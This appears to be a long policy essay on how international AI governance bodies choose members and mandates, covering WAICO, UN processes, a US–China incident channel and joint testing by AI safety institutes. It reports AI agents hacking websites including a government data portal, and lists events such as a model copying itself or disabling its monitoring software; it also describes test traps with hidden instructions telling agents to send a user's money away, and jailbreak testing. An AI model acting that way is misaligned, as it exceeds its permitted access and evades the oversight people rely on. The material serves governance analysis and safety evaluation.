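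WAICO is open on paper, but its membership looks like a club's because of who has chosen to apply. China's leadership alone doesn't explain this, since Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the China-founded Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 despite American objections. The bank offered its members contracts and influence over large loans, whereas WAICO mostly offers access to technology and training, which rich countries already have. Magliveras suggests that states with binding AI rules of their own, such as EU members, will never be interested. That is a strong prediction about an organisation that is five months old. Still, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the July conference, and most of the countries did not sign.

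Open membership therefore doesn't guarantee that many states will join, but it lets a government that changes its mind apply without first passing a political test. It also makes complaints of exclusion harder to justify.

### The universal route through the UN

States don't have to apply to take part in the UN's work on AI, since almost all of them are already UN members. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested parties. It held its first session in July 2026, and further meetings in this UN process are due in December 2026 and May 2027.

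The UN thus has different entry tests for the Dialogue and the panel. Any state may speak in the Dialogue, while panel members are chosen as individuals for their expertise, with a limit on how many can come from one country. This partly avoids the conflict between equality and competence, because a country with no AI industry may still have a citizen who understands the subject.

It also requires very little of anyone. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding law and that no UN treaty to regulate AI is under discussion. Simmel would have predicted roughly this for so large a group. Every government can raise complaints about frontier AI in the Dialogue, but the Dialogue has no way to inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. WAICO's agreement commits it to supporting the UN process, and Magliveras expects that if WAICO ever produced binding rules of its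 own, the UN could hardly leave it out.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a well-known case for limiting membership by political values in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he called his proposal an entente strategy.

1. Nothing about powerful AI guarantees that it will favour democracy. It may help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, so democracies have to work for a better result.
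2. A coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly, and denying or delaying adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
3. The coalition should use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy.
4. As more countries accept, its opponents would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to take the same offer than to keep competing.

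Amodei selects democracies because he wants them to hold the power, which is a different argument from the one about compliance and secrets. On his view, they would still be the right members even if they were mediocre at keeping promises. The fourth step also makes the coalition a route to broad cooperation, although on terms its founders set.

A later essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds a domestic regulator to the plan. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a reply published by the Toda Peace Institute, describes the essay's proposals. Independent assessors would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Internationally, democracies would coordinate their rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict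 adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term hope.

Jordan Ryan supports the idea of a regulator but objects to the coalition. He argues that the dangers would cross its borders, since an engineered disease would infect people regardless of their government's alliances. Checking compliance requires access to the places where the risks are, and some of those will be in rival states. The people expected to follow the rules should also have helped write them. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which included rivals as well as friends. He calls for a General Assembly process on verification, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting standards.

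Ryan also raises a difficulty for his own side. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and abandoned ten years of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing verification early. The rejection is also awkward for the claim that values predict compliance, because a democracy rejected the protocol.

The best answer to Ryan is that broad membership doesn't produce verification either. Nearly every state could belong to a UN verification body, but if the United States and China kept inspectors out, it would have nothing to inspect. The nuclear precedent is also less egalitarian than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between them, and it gives five states a status that no other state can acquire. The IAEA is open to all states but reserves seats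 on its Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A defender of the coalition could add that democracies can start testing models together this year, while a General Assembly process might take ten years.

This answer supports small groups, but it does little to support a coalition chosen by values. It mostly shows that verification depends on the states with the laboratories, including China. A coalition that withholds chips from China gives Beijing a reason to refuse inspection, unless the coalition is prepared to lift those controls in exchange. Amodei's fourth step describes a bargain of that kind, but it depends on the coalition having a lead so large that its rival gives up competing. If the lead is narrow or uncertain, China could reasonably expect to catch up, and neither side would have verification in the meantime.

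The coalition is better suited to tasks that don't need a rival's consent. Democracies could compare confidential test results, secure their own models against theft and align the conditions for releasing a model in their markets. Ryan's objection about verification is a weak argument against any of these tasks.

### Who is owed a say

His other objection, about legitimacy, remains. Guterres put it simply at the Shanghai conference: "Every nation needs a seat at the table," as reported by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily likewise complained in November that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. The argument has three premises.

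1. Frontier AI can seriously harm people in countries that have no part in building it.
2. People whom a decision exposes to serious harm are owed a say in that decision.
3. Only members of the body that takes the decision have a say.

It would follow that every exposed country is owed membership, which for risks as mobile as engineered diseases and cyberattacks means every country.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Ryan notes that many developing countries have hospitals with little spare capacity and weak cyber defences, so the same attack may do more damage there than in the country where a company trained the model.

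The second argument, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, needs some limit. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin found that this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. If only people bound by a rule had a say, a body that tested only its own members' models would owe outsiders nothing, however dangerous the models were. A more reasonable limit would depend on how severe the harm is and whether people can protect themselves from it. A farmer in Zambia would still have a claim under that limit, because she can do nothing about a careless laboratory in California.

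The third premise is false because outsiders can have a say without becoming members. A body can publish draft standards and answer comments in writing. It can admit observers, as WAICO may, or let outside countries elect a few representatives to vote on their behalf. It can also give outsiders a right to timely warnings and compensation, which would not exactly give them a say but would address part of the same complaint.

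Defenders of full membership will point out that governments often ignore consultation when it suits them, and a right to comment achieves little if nobody has to act on the comments. But a vote can also give a country little real power. A small WAICO member has the same vote as China but may have no one able to check a claim about a Chinese model.

Equality among states is also only a rough substitute for equality among people. Lesotho, with a little over two million people, has as many votes in WAICO as China, with 1.4 billion, and some member governments have never let their citizens choose them. An elected government does speak better for its own people, but French voters have not authorised anyone to accept risks on behalf of people in Zambia.

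The strength of a country's claim to a vote depends on the decision. Whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge works is a technical question, and a country exposed to the risk gains little by voting on it, as long as it can see evidence that the test is sound. Expertise cannot settle how much risk a company may impose on strangers for a better product, and those strangers have the strongest claim to help decide. Founders could therefore let a few capable members run the tests and see the confidential results, while a broader council, with voting seats for countries that have no frontier developers, sets the level of risk at which a model must stay off the market.

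If the capable members refuse to be bound by such a council, they could at least publish the level of risk they have chosen and their reasons, so that other governments can object before a model is released and decide whether to allow it in their markets.

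## How narrow the purpose should be

A body with a narrow purpose may still need a broad scope. One that existed only to prevent AI-assisted pandemics, for instance, might have to deal with model testing, laboratory suppliers and the training of public health officials.

### Reasons to keep the mandate narrow

Each clause added to a treaty gives states another reason to refuse it. Suppose ten states are negotiating, each has a 95 percent chance of accepting any given clause, and these chances are independent. The chance that all ten accept a one-clause treaty is about 60 percent. With five clauses, it falls to about 8 percent. In practice, negotiators would drop or soften clauses that any state disliked, so an ambitious draft may well end up narrow or vague.

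Members can also tell whether a narrow body is working. If governments have promised to report certain accidents within three days, anyone who learns of an accident can check the date of the report. A promise to "promote trustworthy AI" is too vague to check this way. But founders may pick a precise target that turns out to be the wrong one. A body could test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, meet its target each year, and still miss a model that escapes its operators' control.

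The members of a narrow body also do not have to like each other's politics. Norway and Iran could agree that a model must not help anyone to culture smallpox. They would make no progress on online speech, because governments disagree about which restrictions are safeguards and which are censorship.

### What a wide mandate can buy

Negotiators can trade one issue for another only if both are under negotiation. In this invented example, a state with frontier developers and a poorer state without any must both consent to any agreement. The numbers are each state's gain or loss.

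| | Frontier state | Poorer state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | +5 | −1 |
| Access to computing power | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |
| Common rules on online content | −4 | +1 |
| All three together | −1 | +4 |

Neither the safety rule nor the access programme would pass alone, because each leaves one state worse off, but together they leave both better off. If the poorer state insists on adding rules on online content, the frontier state will refuse the whole package. Trading is therefore a reason to cover more than one issue, but not every issue.

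Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, whose conjectures about membership came up earlier, had three more about scope. They expected founders to widen a body's scope when:

- more states are involved, since their interests differ more and there are more trades to find
- states quarrel over who gets what, since a state that loses on one issue can gain on another
- states are tempted to cheat, since the others can withhold something the cheat wants on a second issue

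Mitchell and Keilbach's study of environmental agreements fits this reasoning. States that suffer from a neighbour's pollution often widen the deal, either by paying the polluter or, if they are strong enough, by threatening it over something else. For example, the Netherlands agreed in a 1976 convention to pay about a third of the cost of keeping waste salt from French potash mines out of the Rhine. Most countries exposed to frontier AI could not afford to pay the developers' governments, so any payment would probably have to come from those governments instead.

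Poorer states have little reason to join a body that only restrains frontier developers, because they have none to restrain and would benefit from the restraint without joining. Help with their own defences would give them a reason. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This kind of help arguably fits within a narrow safety purpose, but help in building an AI industry does not.

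Risks are also linked, so one incident can involve several of them. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In such a case the developer has lost control of its system, the website's owner has suffered a cyberattack, and a government that suspects a rival may fear something worse. If a body covered only one of these risks, its staff could spend the first hours deciding whether the case fell within its remit.

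### A binding core for extreme risks

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes combining a narrow binding agreement with broader voluntary cooperation. The agreement would cover only two dangers: that developers lose control of the most advanced systems, and that somebody misuses such systems to cause biological, cyber or military harm. Governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, incident reports and model documentation. Everything else, from content rules to industrial policy, would stay with national governments.

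Stauffacher's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators identified the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, based on their size and on judgements about how interconnected, complex and hard to replace they were. These banks had to hold extra capital, accept tighter supervision and plan for their own failure. By his account, governments agreed on shared standards only for these banks and left the rest of banking regulation to each country.

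The banking rules were broader than that suggests. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, had issued minimum capital standards for all internationally active banks since 1988, and it tightened them after the crisis. The special rules for giant banks built on two decades of broader agreement. None of these standards are binding in international law, so each member has to write them into its own law. The precedent supports stricter standards for the most dangerous systems, but it is weak evidence that rivals can begin with a binding treaty.

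Stauffacher would apply the treaty to systems trained with somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb for training is

computing used ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty with its threshold at 10²⁶ would cover this model, and one at 10²⁷ would miss it by a wide margin.

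Any fixed number also goes out of date. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Stauffacher therefore wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly. He adds a second condition, which he words in two ways. In one place a system must show capability "well beyond the prior state of the art", and in another it only needs frontier capabilities. Under the stricter wording, the treaty would cover the first company to build a dangerous system but not a competitor that matched it a month later.

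Including "military harm" makes the core wider than it looks, because armies exist to do harm and few governments will describe their own use of AI as misuse. Founders could avoid this problem by limiting the core to misuse by private groups, but that would leave out some of the most capable actors.

Stauffacher argues that the core must be paired with access to AI, because most nations will reject binding limits if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping it from others. This access would include help with adapting open models, shared regional computing facilities, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. He compares it with the promise of peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and warns that much of the Global South thinks that promise was largely not kept.

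He is probably right about what broad support would require, but it doesn't follow that there will be no binding regime without it. A limit on training depends first on the few states that have frontier developers, and they could start without most of the others. They would need the other states if companies could move their training to a country outside the agreement. Paying for those states' access would then make sense even to a government that didn't care about development.

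### Starting with catastrophe and adding the rest later

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a narrower purpose. Its Global AI Treaty Organisation would start with preventing a catastrophe, the one goal Bayer thinks all states can accept. The treaty would not mention human rights or constitutional values, and members would not have to share resources. They would set up a system to monitor the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), agree on basic safety requirements and prepare a joint response to crises.

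The organisation could later add optional protocols on other goals. Each protocol would bind only the members that accept it, so a government that joined to prevent catastrophes would not be bound by privacy rules because a majority had voted for them. Optional protocols are therefore a good answer to the fear that a narrow body will take on more goals. They do less for states that mainly want access to AI, which would have to join first and hope that a protocol on access followed.

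The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent, since a general convention in 1985 was followed by a protocol with actual limits in 1987. But that protocol addressed the same problem in more depth, while Bayer's would address new problems. Haas expected cooperation to spread to new problems in roughly this way, and it often hasn't.

Bayer argues that leaving out values helps, on the evidence that bodies like the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, cooperate more successfully than others. The comparison is unfair because a standards body has an easier job whether or not it discusses values. Once most companies use a standard, nobody gains much by ignoring it, whereas a state that secretly ignores a limit on dangerous AI might gain a lot.

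She gives more detail in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, where the organisation has a different name but much the same mandate. The mandate would exclude privacy, bias and market regulation. Regions could agree on stricter rules among themselves, and two emergency units could meet within hours of a warning. The organisation would enforce its principles by licensing the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software uses high-risk models. A company that broke the rules could lose its licence and its access keys.

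Although the purpose is minimal, a licensing system for APIs would cover a great deal of ordinary commercial software, and a government might accept the goal but refuse the licences. Bayer admits that people could get around the licences with unregistered APIs or closed systems. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an outside API. Licensing would also miss a model that escaped during training, before its developer had sold access to anybody.

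### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. The two countries share no political values and do not trust each other much, so the arrangement is a good test of the case for a narrow mandate.

Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, though the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.) Neither side gave up much. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

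But the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The leaders may have found it easy to agree partly because they left out the difficult parts. Nobody can check whether a government has kept a promise to report an event that neither side has defined, so the arrangement lacks one of the main advantages of a narrow purpose. The channel is also the only narrow part of the agreement, because a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI can cover anything.

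On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for US–China exchanges on testing models before release and keeping them under human control, along with a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working. He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

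Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the result Bessent publicized afterwards concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Using a drone that chose its own target would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. According to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

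Rivals can therefore agree on something about AI without sharing values, even while one is tightening chip controls on the other. But their most prominent result by the end of November came from the leaders' wider talks, and it was still unclear whether the channel was open.

An older agreement shows what a narrow arrangement between enemies can do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. They banned specific acts, such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and their navies met every year to review complaints. Each navy could find out what had happened by asking its own captains.

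Governments can't do this as easily with AI, because companies run the systems. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October commentary, Lee and Hedlin object that frontier companies in both countries do not currently supply the information an incident channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September doesn't require reports to regulators either. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute.

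The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government does, but Lee and Hedlin write that its oversight is split among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing mandatory and set rules for outside auditors, and they want Beijing to bring authority and expertise together.

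Their objection is convincing for a channel in which each government volunteers news of its own accidents, but weaker for one in which the victim asks. If Chinese engineers found AI agents inside a power company's network, Beijing could ask Washington whether they came from an American laboratory, and an official there could call the few companies that might be responsible. A company might lie or not know, but OpenAI did acknowledge its agents' attacks. Washington would need someone with the authority to get an answer within hours, which is a much smaller reform than the ones Lee and Hedlin propose. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times in November, warned that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack, and this arrangement would help with that too.

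### The Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit

Other governments want more than a telephone line. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that Norway and Finland led in September, calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

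Press reports give different numbers of signatories. The Finnish president's page, dated 21 September, lists 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so Stanciuc's figure of 21 countries may count Finland twice. The list does not include France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32, according to Global Issues.

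The list of signatories gives some support for a narrow mandate. Germany and Norway signed, but so did Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which have very different political systems. They could agree on testing and incident reports without discussing elections. But signing committed them to little, as most have no frontier developer and the call is only for UN members to "explore" an institution. Even this fairly narrow text includes a demand that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

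Access was more prominent at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. There, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged UN members to develop the framework within a year and set up independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to see this work through.

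The UN secretary-general wants countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, learn from each other's serious incidents, and be able to test AI under local conditions. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he has proposed a global fund for AI capacity. According to Xinhua, participants in the summit went further, calling for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argues that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

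Before the summit, Gill had described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. It is hard to see what independent overseers would do with it. They could report on whether countries had followed it, but a government that never adopted the framework would not be accountable under it.

The organisers had left military uses of AI off the agenda. Guterres still called for action against autonomous weapons, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Four days earlier, military AI had been the subject on which Trump and Xi were able to make an announcement. The two strongest military powers may find it easier to agree on limits that bind them both than on sharing chips with other countries. A body with a hundred members could more easily agree on training and test methods.

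### Starting from the problem

In an October 2026 article in IPS Journal, a former OECD official argued that governments should first decide what an international AI body needs to do, then give it the expertise and money to do it. The article's examples include the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

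This advice is sensible, and it resembles Mitrany's. The energy agency shows why it can work. Its founders were all oil consumers who had just been through an embargo, and they could give the agency the definite job of making sure that each member held emergency stocks and shared supplies in a crisis. They didn't need the oil producers' consent.

Governments have not agreed on what the problem with AI is. The IPS Journal article, for example, criticises the UN Security Council for discussing existential risks while leaving out jobs, inequality, mental health and online violence against women, and it proposes that evaluations of frontier AI also consider its effects on people. These are real problems, but they differ enough that a laboratory that can tell whether a model helps with bioweapons may know nothing about teenagers' mental health. When founders decide what "the problem at hand" is,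 they are also choosing between a narrow mandate and a wide one.

The article has better advice on how to run such a body. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, technical staff assess each country, and the other members can approve the assessment even if that country objects. Countries may also use different laws as long as the results are comparable. Both rules would suit a narrow AI body whose members had different legal systems. The article also warns that central banks and supervisors can work together in the Basel Committee because they have similar powers at home, and few countries have any equivalent for AI. This is the same objection Lee and Hedlin raise, and it applies to nearly every country.

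### Whether "safety" is a neutral purpose

Most proposals for a narrow purpose assume that everyone wants safety, even if they disagree about other things. Bayer is unusual in examining this assumption. She concedes that even the goal of avoiding catastrophe presupposes that human life and civilisation have intrinsic value, and that a company might accept a small risk of extinction for a large and likely profit.

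Founders will need to agree on more than that extinction is bad, because "safety" covers different things in different countries. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". An American company that refused to filter political speech could fail a Chinese safety test for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

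Countries with different values can more easily agree on what counts as losing control of an AI system than on what counts as misusing one. If a system copies itself onto computers that its operators don't control, engineers in Beijing and San Francisco can agree that it has happened. To agree that something is misuse, they must also agree on who may use AI for what. A government's hackers and a criminal gang might use the same model to break into the same hospital network, and the government would call only the gang's attack a crime. Misuse is easier to define for biological weapons, because nearly all states have already renounced them by treaty.

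"Human control" has a similar gap, because a surveillance system that obeys a dictator satisfies it. That makes it a poor purpose for a body meant to protect human rights. It is still useful for a body whose members are rivals, since both Trump and Xi endorse it.

Founders who want to avoid these disputes could use the word "safety" only in the preamble and have the treaty's articles list specific events to prevent: a model copies itself without permission, gives a tester working instructions for a pathogen, or disables the software that monitors it. Members could accept the list for different reasons, much as states accept the rules on diplomats. They would still have to decide how much delay and expense they would accept to prevent each event. A government that believes it is about to win the race may accept much less than one that expects only to be affected by the result.

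## What the network of AI safety institutes shows

A treaty that lists forbidden events needs people who can detect them, and rival governments will accept the findings only if their testers measure in compatible ways. The network of AI safety institutes has worked on compatible testing methods since 2024. Its record is short, but no other small technical body for advanced AI has published as much of its joint work.

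### From Bletchley to San Diego

Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to create a network of such bodies. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the American institute as chair. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published shortly before the meeting, described the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a single organisation. The network had no secretariat and no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions, so British and American officials did most of the organising.

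The network has since met in Paris, Vancouver and San Diego, usually alongside a summit or a machine-learning conference. After the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name, which omits the word "safety", and Britain's role as coordinator. When the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it still had the same ten members as in San Francisco. They had just finished their first guidance document, and AISI expected the next ones to deal mainly with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools.

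### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the three institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so it didn't matter much that two of their three public question sets were probably too easy for the model.

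| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, % correct, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared code and transcripts and found that the gap in mathematics came from unintended differences in their software, which extracted the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

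The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams used different methods. These were F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. If a treaty had set a threshold at 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

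The American team also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its examples of reasoning in English. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which followed up on this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented it in Paris that February. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists every member except the United States as a participant.

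Members of the network tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. A third model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes did too.

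Human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, they were weaker in English than in other languages. These results come from a single run with few graders, so the differences between languages are only indicative.

The grading result is more useful. The automated grader's judgments differed from human ones on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted this answer, but the human judged that it encouraged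 the user to go ahead.

The Canadian team found a problem that better translation could not fix. It had translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so what the prompt requested was legal under the law the team applied.

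The third exercise, published for the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) again lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them, although one part of the exercise used American code. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

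The two agents passed 46 and 23 percent of the tasks on average. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks failed in execution. Automated graders did worse than in the earlier exercise, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

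An agent can also seem safe because it is less capable. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that its office was one of three members that ran these tests, along with the British and Australian institutes. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. Two open models tried 119 hacking puzzles, ten times each, while the testers varied one setting at a time. They learned several things about method:

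- Doubling the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens solved almost no more puzzles, even though one model had hit the lower limit in 81 percent of its failures on the harder set.
- Each model solved roughly half of the easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would have been misleading.
- Faults in the test environment may have affected 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle the instructions named a file that did not exist.

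More randomness in the output also made one model worse. This model is listed as Model E in the detailed results but as Model F in the closing recommendations. The error could easily mislead another institute that copied the recommended settings.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then wrote guidance that applies several of these lessons. *Best Practice* (2026) says evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. It also says they should check automated grading against human judgements on a sample of answers.

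The guidance covers only existing automated tests and doesn't address much of what governments fear from frontier AI. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of whether AI helps people do harm. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

### What two institutes can do together

The British and American institutes were working together before the network existed. In a memorandum of understanding signed in April 2024, they planned to test a publicly available model together and explore exchanging staff. Such a memorandum records intentions, and either government can abandon it without breaking the law. Late that year the institutes published the results of tests they had run on two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods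 and findings.

More recently, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a joint test that did not require early access to a model. They tested whether agents leak data in twelve routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The agents had to recognise, for example, that a password is sensitive or that a message was going outside the company. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the idea came from the network's third exercise, in which a larger group that included both institutes found that even harmless requests led agents to mishandle data. The two institutes then designed more realistic tests for this problem.

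Two institutes can also share sensitive information that ten probably can't. Adan and colleagues list information that is safe to exchange, such as testing software and definitions of an incident. An institute may want to withhold a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its abilities, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems. Results about cyberattacks may be too sensitive for some members to see. Companies may also refuse to let an institute test a model if they expect the institute to share the results with nine others.

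For these reasons, the paper advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. The joint tests avoided the problem, since six of the seven main models tested had openly available weights. That made the work easier to share, but members got no practice handling a dangerous result about a model that its developer wanted to keep secret.

The Canadian institute has proposed a rule for such cases which, according to AISI, would have evaluators disclose the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The proposal itself, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, acknowledges that developers, governments and independent researchers will disclose different amounts. So even if the institutes shared this rule, each would still have to decide how much it could tell the others.

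### Who got in

The network did not select its first members by capability. They included Kenya, which had no safety institute and no frontier developer, but not China. Australia also joined, a year before it announced its own institute. That institute was in place by July 2026 and helped write the guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

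Political affinity explains more of the membership. The ten members were the United States and its allies or close partners, including Kenya, which it had designated a major non-NATO ally five months before the San Francisco meeting. Guey and colleagues' comparison of fifteen bodies also classed the network as selecting members by values. But affinity doesn't explain why India, a democracy that set up an institute in 2025, was still not listed as a member in July 2026.

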